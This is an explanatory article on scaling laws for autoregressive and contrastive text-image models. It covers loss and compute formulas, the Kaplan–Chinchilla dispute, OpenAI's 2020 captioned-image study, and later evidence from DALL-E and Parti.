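# Scaling laws for contrastive and autoregressive text-image models

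## Scaling laws and the two kinds of text-image model

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a machine-learning model's error to its size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used in training. Researchers train a family of small models, fit the formula to the results, and extrapolate it to models that would cost too much to build by trial and error. The best-known laws concern language models. Text-image models, which learn from pictures and their captions, also have scaling laws, and these fall into two groups because the models can be trained in two quite different ways. An autoregressive model, such as the first version of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, predicts captions and pictures piece by piece. A contrastive model, such as OpenAI's CLIP, learns to match captions with pictures.

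### Loss, tokens and compute

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training adjusts them to minimise a single number, the loss. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, likens this to fitting a line or a cubic through data points, and stresses the need to test the result on data kept out of the fit, since a network might memorise its training data. Scaling laws usually describe the loss on this held-out data. When every training example is new to the model, the loss during training is just as good a measure.

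At each position in a sequence, a model that predicts sequences assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a piece of a word, a pixel value or a code for a patch of an image. Its loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and one tenth gives 2.30. A model that assigns equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 32,000 has a loss of 10.37 nats per token, which *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) lists as the starting value for one well-known family of language models. Large trained language models reach around 2 nats per token, which is about the uncertainty of an even choice among seven tokens. Nats per token of text and nats per token of image are not comparable, because the two kinds of token carry different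 amounts of information.

Three letters recur in the formulas. N is the number of parameters, D the amount of training data processed, in tokens, and C the training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. They are tied together by a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6ND

The factor of six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI study that made scaling laws famous. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter to process one token, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds four. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs. The rule leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another across a long context, but the effect is usually small.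 *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared the rule with a full count for six models and found that the full count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times the estimate.

### The two standard formulas

The simpler formula follows one resource at a time. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, wrote it as

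L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

where x is N, D or C, and the other resources are plentiful enough not to hold the model back. L∞ is the floor, or irreducible loss: the value that the loss approaches with unlimited scale. The second term is the reducible loss, the part that scale can remove. The constant x₀ sets the units, and the exponent α sets how fast the reducible loss falls.

Henighan and colleagues interpret the two terms using information theory. They take the floor as an estimate of the data's entropy, the unpredictability that no model could remove, since many different words can follow the same sentence. They take the reducible loss as an estimate of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the extra loss that arises because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. This interpretation assumes that an infinitely large model with unlimited data would match the data exactly. The floor is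 also an extrapolation, since nobody has trained a model that reached it. For language, Henighan and colleagues could not estimate it meaningfully even from the largest models of the time, and the language fits of 2020 omit it.

Small exponents are easier to interpret as percentages. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the scaled quantity by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. With an exponent of 0.15, the factor is 0.71, a cut of about 29%. Halving the quantity takes about a million times the compute with an exponent of 0.05 and about a hundred times with 0.15.

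The meaning of a scaling exponent depends on whether it applies to the whole loss or only to the part above a floor. Take a model with a loss of 3.0 nats. If the law has no floor and an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute brings the loss to 2.67. If the law has a floor of 1.8 and an exponent of 0.15, only the 1.2 nats above the floor shrink, and the loss falls to 2.65. The two results are nearly the same, although one exponent is three times the other. The difference is larger after a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, when the loss is 1.89 under the first law and 2.10 under the second.

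For loss against compute, Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of 0.057 (0.050 after a correction for batch size) with no floor, while fits to Hoffmann and colleagues' data, with a floor, give 0.155 to 0.178. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) simulated training curves from Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula. They restricted the curves to the small models Kaplan and colleagues had used, counted parameters the same way as that study, and fitted a law with no floor, which gave an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069. Most of the apparent disagreement therefore came from differences in model size, parameter counting and whether the fit included a floor. One should check whether both papers fitted a floor before comparing their exponents.

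The other standard formula, from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, handles model size and data together:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is again the floor. A/N^α is the penalty for the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the penalty for its finite training data. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the original data points from a figure, refitted the formula and found that the originally published constants fitted poorly. The original fitting routine had stopped too early, and rounding made the fit worse. Their refitted constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

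Two DeepMind language models illustrate the formula. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same amount of compute. The corrected formula gives Gopher a size penalty of 0.05 nats and a data penalty of 0.13, for a predicted loss of 2.00. Chinchilla's penalties are 0.08 and 0.08, for a predicted loss of 1.97. The predicted losses differ by only about 0.03 nats, but on MMLU, a test of exam questions in 57 subjects, Hoffmann and colleagues measured 67.6% for Chinchilla against 60.0% for Gopher. The models differed in a few other details, including the optimiser, so the gain does not come purely from how compute was split between parameters and data. Still, small differences in loss near the floor can clearly accompany large differences in what a model can do.

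The formula assumes that no training token is repeated. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, point out that this assumption is becoming less realistic as compute outgrows the supply of good text. They extend the data term so that a repeated token counts for less than a new one. Repetition matters at least as much for captioned images, which many studies reuse several times.

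### How an autoregressive text-image model learns

Autoregressive models turn a picture into a sequence so that the methods of language modeling apply unchanged. Henighan and colleagues did this directly, joining the caption's tokens and the red, green and blue values of every pixel (each a whole number from 0 to 255) into a single list.

For a 32 by 32 pixel picture captioned "a red bus", the caption gives perhaps three tokens and the picture 3,072. Given "a red", the model assigns a probability to "bus". Given the whole caption, it assigns a probability to each possible red value of the first pixel, and it continues in this way to the last pixel. Assigning equal probability to all 256 values gives a loss of 5.55 nats per pixel value. Conditioning on neighbouring pixels lowers the loss a lot, and conditioning on the caption lowers it a little further. To generate a picture, one supplies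 the caption, draws the first pixel value from the model's probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats. The same procedure generates captions if the picture is placed before the text.

Raw pixels make long sequences, so a separate network usually compresses the picture into codes from a fixed list. One version that Henighan and colleagues used turned a 64 by 64 picture into 256 codes, each drawn from a list of 4,096. With either pixels or codes, the picture supplies most of the tokens, so an unweighted average of the loss over the sequence would contain almost no information about the caption. This is a good reason to fit the text and image parts of the loss separately.

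### How a contrastive model learns

A contrastive model measures how well an image and a text match, and does not generate either. It has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector (a list of a few hundred numbers). Training adjusts the encoders so that the vectors of a picture and its own caption point in similar directions, and those of mismatched pictures and captions point in different ones. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors.

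A batch might contain photographs of a bus, a cat and a beach, each with its caption. The encoders produce three image vectors and three text vectors, and comparing each image with each caption gives a three-by-three table of similarities, with the correct pairs on the diagonal. The model converts the bus photograph's row into probabilities, say 0.7 for the bus caption, 0.2 for the beach and 0.1 for the cat. The loss on that row is −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats. The model repeats this calculation for the other rows, and for the columns, which match captions to images. The average is called the InfoNCE loss, and training lowers it.

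The loss of a contrastive model depends on how many wrong answers the batch contains. Guessing evenly among three captions gives a loss of 1.10 nats. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) used batches of about 86,000 to 88,000 pairs, where an even guess gives a loss of 11.4 nats. A contrastive loss of 1 nat therefore cannot be interpreted without the batch size, and it has no direct relation to the nats per token of an autoregressive model. Data are also counted differently. "Samples seen" counts every image-text pair processed in training, including repeats, while "unique pairs" counts each pair once. Ten passes over 400 million unique pairs make 4 billion samples seen.

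Partly for these reasons, researchers often judge contrastive models by a task instead of by their loss. The standard task is zero-shot classification, in which the model sorts pictures into categories without having received any labelled examples for the task. Cherti and colleagues describe the procedure, which follows the original CLIP work. For each category, researchers write a few short descriptions, such as "a photo of a bus", run them through the text encoder and average the resulting vectors. They then run the picture through the image encoder and choose the category whose vector is most similar to the picture's. If a photograph has a similarity of 0.31 with "bus", 0.22 with "tram" and 0.12 with "cat", the model classifies it as a bus. Adding a category only requires writing another description. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, CLIP raised the best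 zero-shot accuracy from 12% to 76%. A scaling law for such a model typically tracks the error rate, so an exponent of 0.15 would mean 29% fewer mistakes for ten times the compute.

### Splitting a compute budget

Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget can buy a large model and train it briefly, or a small one and train it for long. The compute-optimal choice is the split that gives the lowest loss. One can derive it from the two-variable formula by substituting D = C/6N and setting the slope with respect to N to zero, which gives the condition αA/N^α = βB/D^β. It follows that the best model size grows as C^a and the best amount of data as C^b, with

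a = β/(α + β) and b = α/(α + β)

If the two penalties shrink at the same rate, a and b are both one half, and model and data should grow in proportion. If the data penalty shrinks faster than the size penalty, a developer needs relatively little extra data and should put more of the budget into the model.

The IsoFLOP method finds the same exponents without relying on the formula. ("IsoFLOP" just means equal compute.) Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, lay out its steps:

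1. Choose several compute budgets, and for each one train models of different sizes, giving every model the number of tokens that uses up the budget exactly.
2. For each budget, plot loss against the logarithm of model size, fit a parabola and read off the size at the bottom.
3. Plot those best sizes against compute on logarithmic axes. The slope of the line is a.

For example, 10²¹ FLOPs is enough to train a model with 1 billion parameters on 167 billion tokens, 3 billion parameters on 56 billion tokens, or 10 billion parameters on 17 billion tokens. The corrected formula of Besiroglu and colleagues predicts losses of 2.34, 2.31 and 2.36, respectively. The minimum is near 3 billion parameters, and a model about three times larger or smaller has a loss only a few hundredths of a nat higher. Because the loss changes so little near the minimum, the exact optimal size is hard to locate.

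DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft have all used this method, but Czech and colleagues show that it is biased. The loss curve is never a true parabola, and when α and β differ it is also lopsided, so the bottom of the fitted parabola misses the real minimum. Experimenters also do not always centre their model sizes on the minimum, which adds to the error. On data from Meta's Llama 3 language models, the method overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60%, an error equivalent to wasting 6.5% of the training budget. In simulations based on a published multimodal model, with one exponent nearly twice the other, the waste reached 10%. Unequal exponents are more common in multimodal data, so IsoFLOP results for text-image models should be treated with somewhat more caution than those for text.

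### Kaplan against Chinchilla

The most consequential dispute about scaling laws concerned the exponent a. Using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the data only as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times larger but less than double the data. Developers acted on this finding, training GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), Gopher (280 billion) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) on roughly 300 billion tokens each.

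Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and estimated a in three ways: from the lower edge of all their training curves, by the IsoFLOP method, and from the two-variable formula. They got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, which suggests that model and data should grow about equally, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They built Chinchilla to check this, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test. However, the constants from the third method implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's scale. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected those constants and got a = 0.51 and a ratio near 20, which agrees with the other two methods. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) later found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the parameter counts behind the analysis were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the ratio stays around 20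 whichever count one uses.

Hoffmann and colleagues gave a plausible explanation for the earlier study's error, but it turned out to be mostly wrong. They blamed the learning rate, the size of the adjustments made in training, which developers normally reduce towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all models, so short runs stopped before the reduction took effect. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the old result on two text datasets and then changed one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs.

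| Setup (each row builds on the one above, except as noted) | a, OpenWebText2 | a, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the model's last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size (no decay) | 0.52 | 0.50 |

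(The reproduction starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw figure was 0.88; they reached 0.73 by adjusting for batch size.)

The biggest step comes from how compute was counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the layers that convert between tokens and vectors, including the last one, which computes the probabilities. This omits about 10% of the compute in a large model and about 90% in the smallest, and because the error shrinks as models grow, it distorts the fitted slope. The next problem was the warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises to its full value. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, longer than the entire ideal training run of a small one, so the small models seemed to need more data than they did. Finally, the batches were too large for small models, which got only a few hundred updates. Reducing the learning rate at the end of training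 lowers the loss but hardly changes the exponent, which reaches 0.50 in the last row of the table with a constant learning rate.

Pearce and Song reached a compatible answer largely by algebra. Starting from the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, they used the older way of counting parameters and the older range of model sizes, and obtained an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. In a small experiment with five models of under 5 million parameters, changing the counting method alone moved a from 0.49 to 0.74. They attribute most of the discrepancy to counting, whereas Porian and colleagues, who set out to explain the raw 0.88, also attribute it to the warmup and the optimiser. The case for near-equal growth in language models is strong under either explanation. But near-equal growth gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, and developers of small and medium-sized models now often train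 far past that point on purpose because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

The first scaling study to include text-image models, by Henighan and colleagues, appeared before any of these corrections. It estimated the exponent *a* at about 0.7 for every type of data it covered, and Porian and colleagues note that it also miscounted the last layer and used too long a warmup.

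## OpenAI's 2020 study of generating images from captions

In October 2020, Henighan and colleagues published scaling laws for models that generate images from captions. The study also covered uncaptioned images, video and mathematics problems, and compared them all with earlier results for language. Captioned images are a small part of the study, so answering several questions means relying on the experiments with uncaptioned images.

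### Design

The models were transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-3 and most later language models. Each training example paired a caption with a 32-by-32-pixel picture. The caption took up 128 tokens, so short captions were padded and long ones were cut off. The picture took up 3,072 tokens, three per pixel (red, green and blue), which brought the total to 3,200. The pairs came from web searches, and Henighan and colleagues did not report how many there were.

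Putting the caption before the picture gives a text-to-image model, and the reverse order gives an image-to-text model. Models that handled both directions did poorly in early trials, so the team trained ten text-to-image models, with about 98,000 to 679 million parameters, and eight separate image-to-text models, with up to 157 million. Every model trained for at least 250,000 updates on batches of 128 pairs, or at least 32 million pairs counting repeats.

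Training minimised a weighted sum of two averages, one over the colour values and one over the caption tokens:

L = 9 × L(image) + L(text)

The team chose the factor of nine by trying several weightings. This factor gives the caption 10% of the weight. A plain average over the sequence would give it only 4%, because the picture supplies 96% of the tokens.

### The fitted laws

| Fitted quantity | Text-to-image | Image-to-text |
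|---|---|---|
| Image loss against model size | 2.0 + (N/5.1×10³)^−0.16 | 2.0 + (N/5.5×10³)^−0.15 |
| Text loss against model size | (N/5.6×10⁸)^−0.037 | (N/7.0×10⁸)^−0.039 |
| Combined loss against compute | 1.93 + (C/1.5×10⁻⁶)^−0.15 | 1.97 + (C/1.5×10⁻⁶)^−0.16 |
| Best model size for a given compute | (C/9.4×10⁻¹³)^0.70 | (C/3.3×10⁻¹²)^0.72 |

Losses are in nats per token. N excludes the layers that convert between tokens and vectors, as in the earlier work of Kaplan and colleagues. C is in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

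The compute laws describe the combined loss, so the study has no separate compute law for image or text loss. Henighan and colleagues did not explain how they scaled the combination, but the numbers fit a weighted average with nine parts image to one part text. The largest text-to-image model used at least 4.8 petaflop-days. For a model of its size, the separate fits give an image loss of 2.15 and a text loss of 0.99, which average to 2.04 with those weights, the same value the compute law gives.

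If a developer increases the compute for a text-to-image model from 1 to 10 petaflop-days, the reducible loss falls from 0.134 to 0.095 nats, a cut of 29%. The total loss falls only from about 2.06 to 2.02 nats, less than 2%, because well over 90% of it is irreducible.

Small changes in loss per colour value also add up over a whole picture. Going from 68 million to 680 million parameters lowers the fitted image loss by about 0.07 nats per colour value, or roughly 200 nats over the 3,072 values in a picture.

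The compute fit's floor of 1.93 probably includes some text loss that much larger models could still remove. The text loss has no fitted floor of its own, and it falls so slowly that it looks nearly constant over the range of the experiments. With a weight of one tenth, it adds about 0.1 nats to the combined loss, as much as the largest model's entire reducible loss.

The last row of the table implies a best model size of about 260 million parameters at 1 petaflop-day and 1.3 billion at 10. The exponent relating best size to compute is probably too high, since the study shared several of the flaws that inflated the same exponent for language. In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) used the IsoFLOP method on uncaptioned 32-by-32-pixel images and got an exponent of 0.55, where Henighan and colleagues had found 0.65.

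### The floor as the entropy of the data

Henighan and colleagues' reading of the floor as entropy, and of the reducible loss as divergence, rests on an identity from information theory. If P is the true distribution of the data and Q is the model's, then

average loss = S(P) + KL(P‖Q)

S(P) is the entropy, and KL(P‖Q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions match. For example, if a pixel is dark three quarters of the time and light otherwise, and the rest of the picture doesn't help predict which, its entropy is 0.56 nats. A model that gives dark and light equal probability has a loss of 0.69 nats, so its divergence is 0.13 nats. A perfect model would still have a loss of 0.56 nats.

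The identity is exact, but equating S(P) with the fitted floor assumes that a transformer of unlimited scale would match P. Any error that scale could not remove would raise the floor and be mistaken for entropy. The extrapolation also has to be right. Henighan and colleagues were wary of extrapolating from the fits against model size because their largest models had not finished improving, and they trusted the fits against compute more.

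The study's best evidence comes from images of 8 by 8 pixels. The loss floor for these is about 600 nats per image, and the fit puts a model with a billion parameters only about 4 nats above it, so the law held almost down to the floor. OpenAI also estimated the floor from models trained on datasets of different sizes and got 599 nats, compared with 602 from the compute trend. For images of 16 by 16 pixels, the two estimates were 2,013 and 2,023 nats. This agreement suggests the curve fitting is sound, but it cannot rule out an error common to all transformers, because both estimates rely on them.

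The compute needed to approach the irreducible loss rises steeply with image size. According to the fits, getting within 1 nat per image of that loss would take about 2,000 petaflop-days for 8 by 8 pixels, 2 × 10¹⁰ for 16 by 16 and 3 × 10²⁶ for 32 by 32. Henighan and colleagues did not expect practical tasks to require anything close to a perfect model.

The floor also depends on how the pictures are encoded as tokens. Raw pictures of 32 by 32 pixels have a floor of 6,806 nats. The same pictures at 64 by 64 pixels have a floor of 1,047 nats when a separate network compresses them into 256 codes, and 3,246 nats with 1,024 codes. The larger pictures seem to contain less information because the compression discards detail. The floor estimates the entropy of a particular sequence of tokens, so comparing floors across encodings does not show how much information the pictures themselves contain.

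### Classification near the floor

Henighan and colleagues tested whether more scale still helps when a model's loss is already close to the floor. They used the models they had trained on about 100 million uncaptioned 32 by 32 web images, and replaced each model's output layer with a new one that sorts pictures into the thousand ImageNet categories. They then fine-tuned the whole network, training it further on this classification task. For comparison, they trained networks of the same sizes on the task from scratch.

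Pretraining helped the large models a great deal but the small ones hardly at all. The pretrained models' classification loss and error rate both followed a power law in model size, with no sign of levelling off. These models continued to improve well beyond the size at which networks trained from scratch began to overfit, even though their image-generation loss had started to flatten at around 10 million parameters.

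Henighan and colleagues concluded that a good deal of meaningful information lies in the "last few bits" above the floor. This is plausible because small changes in loss per colour value add up over a whole picture. Between 10 million and 400 million parameters, the fitted generation loss falls by only about 3%, from 2.41 to 2.33 nats per colour value, but this amounts to some 250 nats per picture. Naming one of a thousand categories takes at most 6.9 nats, so a model can learn a lot about what is in a picture while its average loss barely changes. They also offered a second explanation, that pretraining simply guards against overfitting, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two. It does undermine the idea that a model has stopped getting more useful when its loss curve flattens. However, it involved no captions, so it gives no direct evidence about how well generated pictures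 match a request.

The loss also improved with scale on each of a thousand test pictures, following nearly the same kind of curve as the average. Between a model with 100,000 parameters and one with 400 million, it improved most on colourful scenes with crowds and least on black-and-white pictures or plain backgrounds.

### How much the caption contributes

The loss on a captioned picture mixes two abilities: modeling pictures in general, and using the caption. To isolate the second, Henighan and colleagues measured the mutual information between caption and picture, which is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For a text-to-image model they computed the loss on each picture twice, with its caption and with a blank caption, and subtracted:

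mutual information ≈ L(image, blank caption) − L(image, real caption)

For an image-to-text model they compared the loss on the caption with and without the picture.

A model that has always seen a caption may do badly without one for reasons unrelated to the missing information. The team therefore fine-tuned each model for 10,000 steps on an even mixture of examples with and without captions (or pictures). Without this step, the measured mutual information was about twice as large. As a check, they trained some text-to-image models from scratch with 5% blank captions and got very similar results.

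Models with around a billion parameters extracted about 8 nats of information about the picture from an average caption. Since e⁸ is about 3,000, this is equivalent to picking one of 3,000 equally likely options. The total loss is roughly 6,600 nats per picture, so a model could ignore its captions entirely and its loss would rise by little more than a tenth of a percent. Almost all of what the model learns to predict is texture, colour and shape that the caption does not specify. A scaling law for total image loss is therefore a very weak guide to whether a picture matches its caption.

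In the study, the loss floor is 2.0 nats per colour value for captioned pictures and 2.20 for uncaptioned pictures of the same size. The gap is about 600 nats per picture, far more than captions could account for, so it most likely reflects the different image collections.

Mutual information grew with the logarithm of model size:

mutual information ≈ λ × log(N/N₀)

Each tenfold increase in parameters therefore adds about the same number of nats. The constants λ and N₀ differ between the two directions. Henighan and colleagues did not derive this formula for captioned images, but they derived a similar one for how much the first half of a passage of text reveals about the second. That quantity depends on model size only through the model's loss, and a power law with a very small exponent is hard to distinguish from a straight line in log N. By that reasoning, the logarithm approximates a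 curve that eventually flattens.

They also divided the mutual information by the text loss to get the share of the caption's information that bears on the picture. They called this ratio the infogain, and it cannot exceed 1. It reached about 10% in the largest text-to-image models. Because many web captions have little to do with their pictures, the team asked when the ratio would reach 20% rather than 100%. They estimated that text-to-image models would get there at about 3 trillion parameters. That estimate implies a gain of only about three percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, and it extrapolates to a model more than 4,000 times larger than any they had trained. They described 20% as "far out of reach" for image-to-text models.

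The study's best-known result is an estimate of how many words a picture is worth. Excluding padding, the largest image-to-text models had a loss of 2.6 nats per caption token, or roughly 3.4 nats per word. Dividing eight nats by 3.4 gives a little over two, so a picture of 32 by 32 pixels was worth "only about 2-3 words" to these models.

The 8-nat figure is best treated as rough. Henighan and colleagues used it for both directions, yet they also reported that mutual information was much larger for text-to-image models. At the fitted text loss of about 1 nat per token, a 128-token caption comes to roughly 127 nats, and 10% of that is 13 nats, not 8. The fits also show almost no reduction in text loss when the image comes before the caption. At 157 million parameters, the text loss is 1.05 nats per token in the text-to-image models and 1.06 in the image-to-text models.

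The method has a deeper weakness, too. The subtraction gives the true mutual information only if the model is equally far from perfect with and without a caption. Written out,

measured value = true mutual information + excess loss with a blank caption − excess loss with a real caption

The reducible loss of the largest text-to-image model is about 465 nats per picture. If the two excess losses differed by 2%, the measured value would be off by 9 nats, which is more than the result itself. Fine-tuning on blank captions reduces this error but isn't guaranteed to remove it. The measurement also covers only what a particular model extracts, so "2-3 words" is a result for small models and thumbnail pictures, not a measure of how much captions and pictures have in common.

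### Dataset size, and a contradiction between two laws

Henighan and colleagues did not measure how the loss on captioned pictures depends on dataset size. They fitted that relationship for mathematics problems and for uncaptioned pictures of 8 by 8 and 16 by 16 pixels, but their additional results on captioned pictures concern only mutual information. The study therefore cannot show how many image-text pairs a model of a given size needs, or how much repeating pairs hurts performance.

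The curves for small pictures reproduced a puzzle about two laws that Kaplan and colleagues had found in language. L(D) is the lowest loss that a model of any size can reach with D tokens of data, however long it trains. L(C) is the lowest loss for a compute budget C, divided optimally between model size and training length. L(D) limits how low L(C) can go, because a training run that processes D tokens cannot use more than D tokens of data.

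In the fits for language, L(C) falls as C^−0.050, while the compute-optimal amount of data grows only as C^0.26. Since L(D) falls as D^−0.095, the limit set by the data falls as C^(−0.095 × 0.26), or about C^−0.025. The predicted loss falls faster than this limit and must eventually drop below it. Beyond that point, the laws imply that a model learns more from its data than the data contain. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the two curves cross at about 10,000 petaflop-days, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token, and considered the scale uncertain by a factor of ten either way. They suggested that 1.7 nats per token might be a rough estimate of the entropy of language.

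For 16 by 16 pictures, Henighan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.74, which leaves the data to grow as C^0.26, and the compute trend again crosses L(D). Changing the exponent for model size by 5% moves the crossing point a great deal. At least one of the trends has to break down by that point. They proposed that this happens because small models learn only part of what they could from each example in one pass, while larger models learn more, so their training curves move closer to L(D). Once a model learns nearly everything in the first pass, making it larger brings little further benefit, and the compute trend has to bend and follow L(D).

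The blogger nostalgebraist explained the idea in *the scaling inconsistency* by comparing training to quarrying. A bigger model is a better machine for extracting stone, and more data is a bigger quarry. Improving the machine is the most efficient way to get more stone as long as the machine leaves most of it behind, but no machine can extract more than the quarry holds. Nostalgebraist argued that GPT-3 was already close to this limit, that developers would soon have to shift resources from model size to data, and that text alone would allow little further progress.

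The forecast about data was right, but the contradiction seems to have come largely from the skewed allocation. If data grow as C^0.5, as Hoffmann and colleagues later found for language, the limit falls as C^−0.048, which almost exactly matches the slope of L(C), so any crossing would be very far away. This correction is rough because better training would also change the other exponents. Hoffmann and colleagues' two-variable formula avoids the problem entirely, because its size penalty always keeps a finite model's loss above the limit set by its data.

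### DALL-E

On 5 January 2021, about ten weeks after the study, OpenAI announced a much larger text-to-image model. OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021) described it as a 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 trained on pairs of captions and pictures. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021) gave the details the following month. Ramesh had also advised on the captioned-picture experiments in the 2020 study, and the two projects used the same approach. A transformer takes the caption as input and then predicts the picture one token at a time, and the picture tokens get most of the weight in the loss.

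| | Largest text-to-image model of the 2020 study | DALL-E |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 679 million | 12 billion |
| Picture size in pixels | 32 by 32 | 256 by 256 |
| Picture tokens | 3,072 colour values | 1,024 codes from a list of 8,192 |
| Caption tokens | 128 | 256 |
| Weight of the text loss | 1/10 | 1/8 |
| Pairs processed in training | at least 32 million | 440 million |

Training DALL-E took about 4 × 10²² FLOPs, or 470 petaflop-days, by the C ≈ 6ND rule. That is up to a hundred times the compute used to train the largest model in the earlier study. DALL-E trained on each of its 250 million unique text-image pairs a little under twice on average.

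The main change was to replace raw pixels with codes. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values, which would have taken far too much memory, and the codes cut that number by a factor of 192. Ramesh and colleagues had a second reason, which fits the mutual-information results. A model trained to predict pixels uses much of its capacity on fine local detail, leaving less for the larger structure that makes objects recognisable. The codes remove much of that detail in advance, though this sometimes loses things like the texture of fur or the writing on a shop sign.

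OpenAI published no scaling law for DALL-E. Ramesh and colleagues mention smaller versions, including preliminary models of up to 1.2 billion parameters trained on 3.3 million pairs, but did not fit a curve of loss against model size, data or compute. The 2020 laws cannot be applied to DALL-E because they are for raw colour values and different text-image pairs, and changing the encoding alone shifts the lowest achievable loss by thousands of nats per image.

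Ramesh and colleagues judged DALL-E mainly by its pictures. In a comparison with an earlier system, DF-GAN, five people voted on each pair of pictures, and the majority found DALL-E's more realistic 90% of the time and a better match to the caption 93% of the time. These results depend partly on a contrastive model, which picked the best match for each caption from 512 candidates generated by DALL-E. In one preliminary experiment, filling the empty caption positions with special learned padding tokens raised the loss on held-out data, but the model did better on captions unlike those in its training set, and they kept the padding.

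## Later image generators: when lower loss means better pictures

Most of OpenAI's 2020 measurements came from pictures of 32 by 32 pixels or smaller, and they did not establish whether a lower loss makes generated pictures look better. Later researchers trained models at 256 by 256 pixels and measured both picture quality and loss. The loss kept falling smoothly as models grew, while picture quality improved with it in some designs but stalled in others.

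### Scoring generated pictures

The usual measure of picture quality is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. Researchers run thousands of real and generated pictures through an image-recognition network called Inception and record the features it computes for each one. They then summarise each collection by the averages μ of the features and their covariances Σ (how the features vary, singly and together), and compute

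FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature averages 5 in real pictures with a standard deviation of 2, and 4 in generated ones with a standard deviation of 1, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. A lower distance is better. FID penalises a lack of variety as well as visible flaws, but it doesn't measure whether a picture matches its caption.

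GenEval tests how well a model follows prompts. It has 553 prompts covering six skills: drawing one object, drawing two objects, counting, colour, position, and giving each of two objects the right colour. The model draws four pictures for each prompt, and object-detection software checks whether they contain what the prompt asked for. The overall score, between 0 and 1, is the average of the six skill scores.

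### Parti

*Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes Google's Parti, which follows the same general plan as DALL-E. It uses the same picture size and number of codes, and predicts the codes row by row from the caption. The team trained four sizes of the model on the same data and measured FID on MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs not used for training. For each caption, a separate model picked the best of 16 generated pictures.

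| Parameters | FID | Exponent since the previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 14.10 | – |
| 750 million | 10.71 | 0.36 |
| 3 billion | 8.10 | 0.20 |
| 20 billion | 7.23 | 0.06 |

The exponents in the last column, calculated from the published scores, fall steeply as the model grows, whereas they would be constant if FID followed a power law in model size. Part of the reason could be that FID has a floor, since a random sample of real MS-COCO photographs scores 2.47. But even after subtracting 2.47 from every score, the exponents still fall from 0.45 to 0.27 to 0.09. The training loss also improved with size, although Yu and colleagues did not fit a scaling law to it.

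Five people judged each pair of pictures from the two largest models, the only ones compared this way, on about 1,600 varied prompts. A majority of the five preferred the 20-billion-parameter model's picture for realism 56.8% of the time and for its match to the prompt 62.7% of the time. The larger model's advantage in matching prompts was clearest for written words, unusual perspectives and imaginary scenes, and there was no advantage for fruit, vegetables and plants. The improvement in FID from 8.10 to 7.23 does not show any of this because it was measured on MS-COCO captions, which mostly describe everyday scenes.

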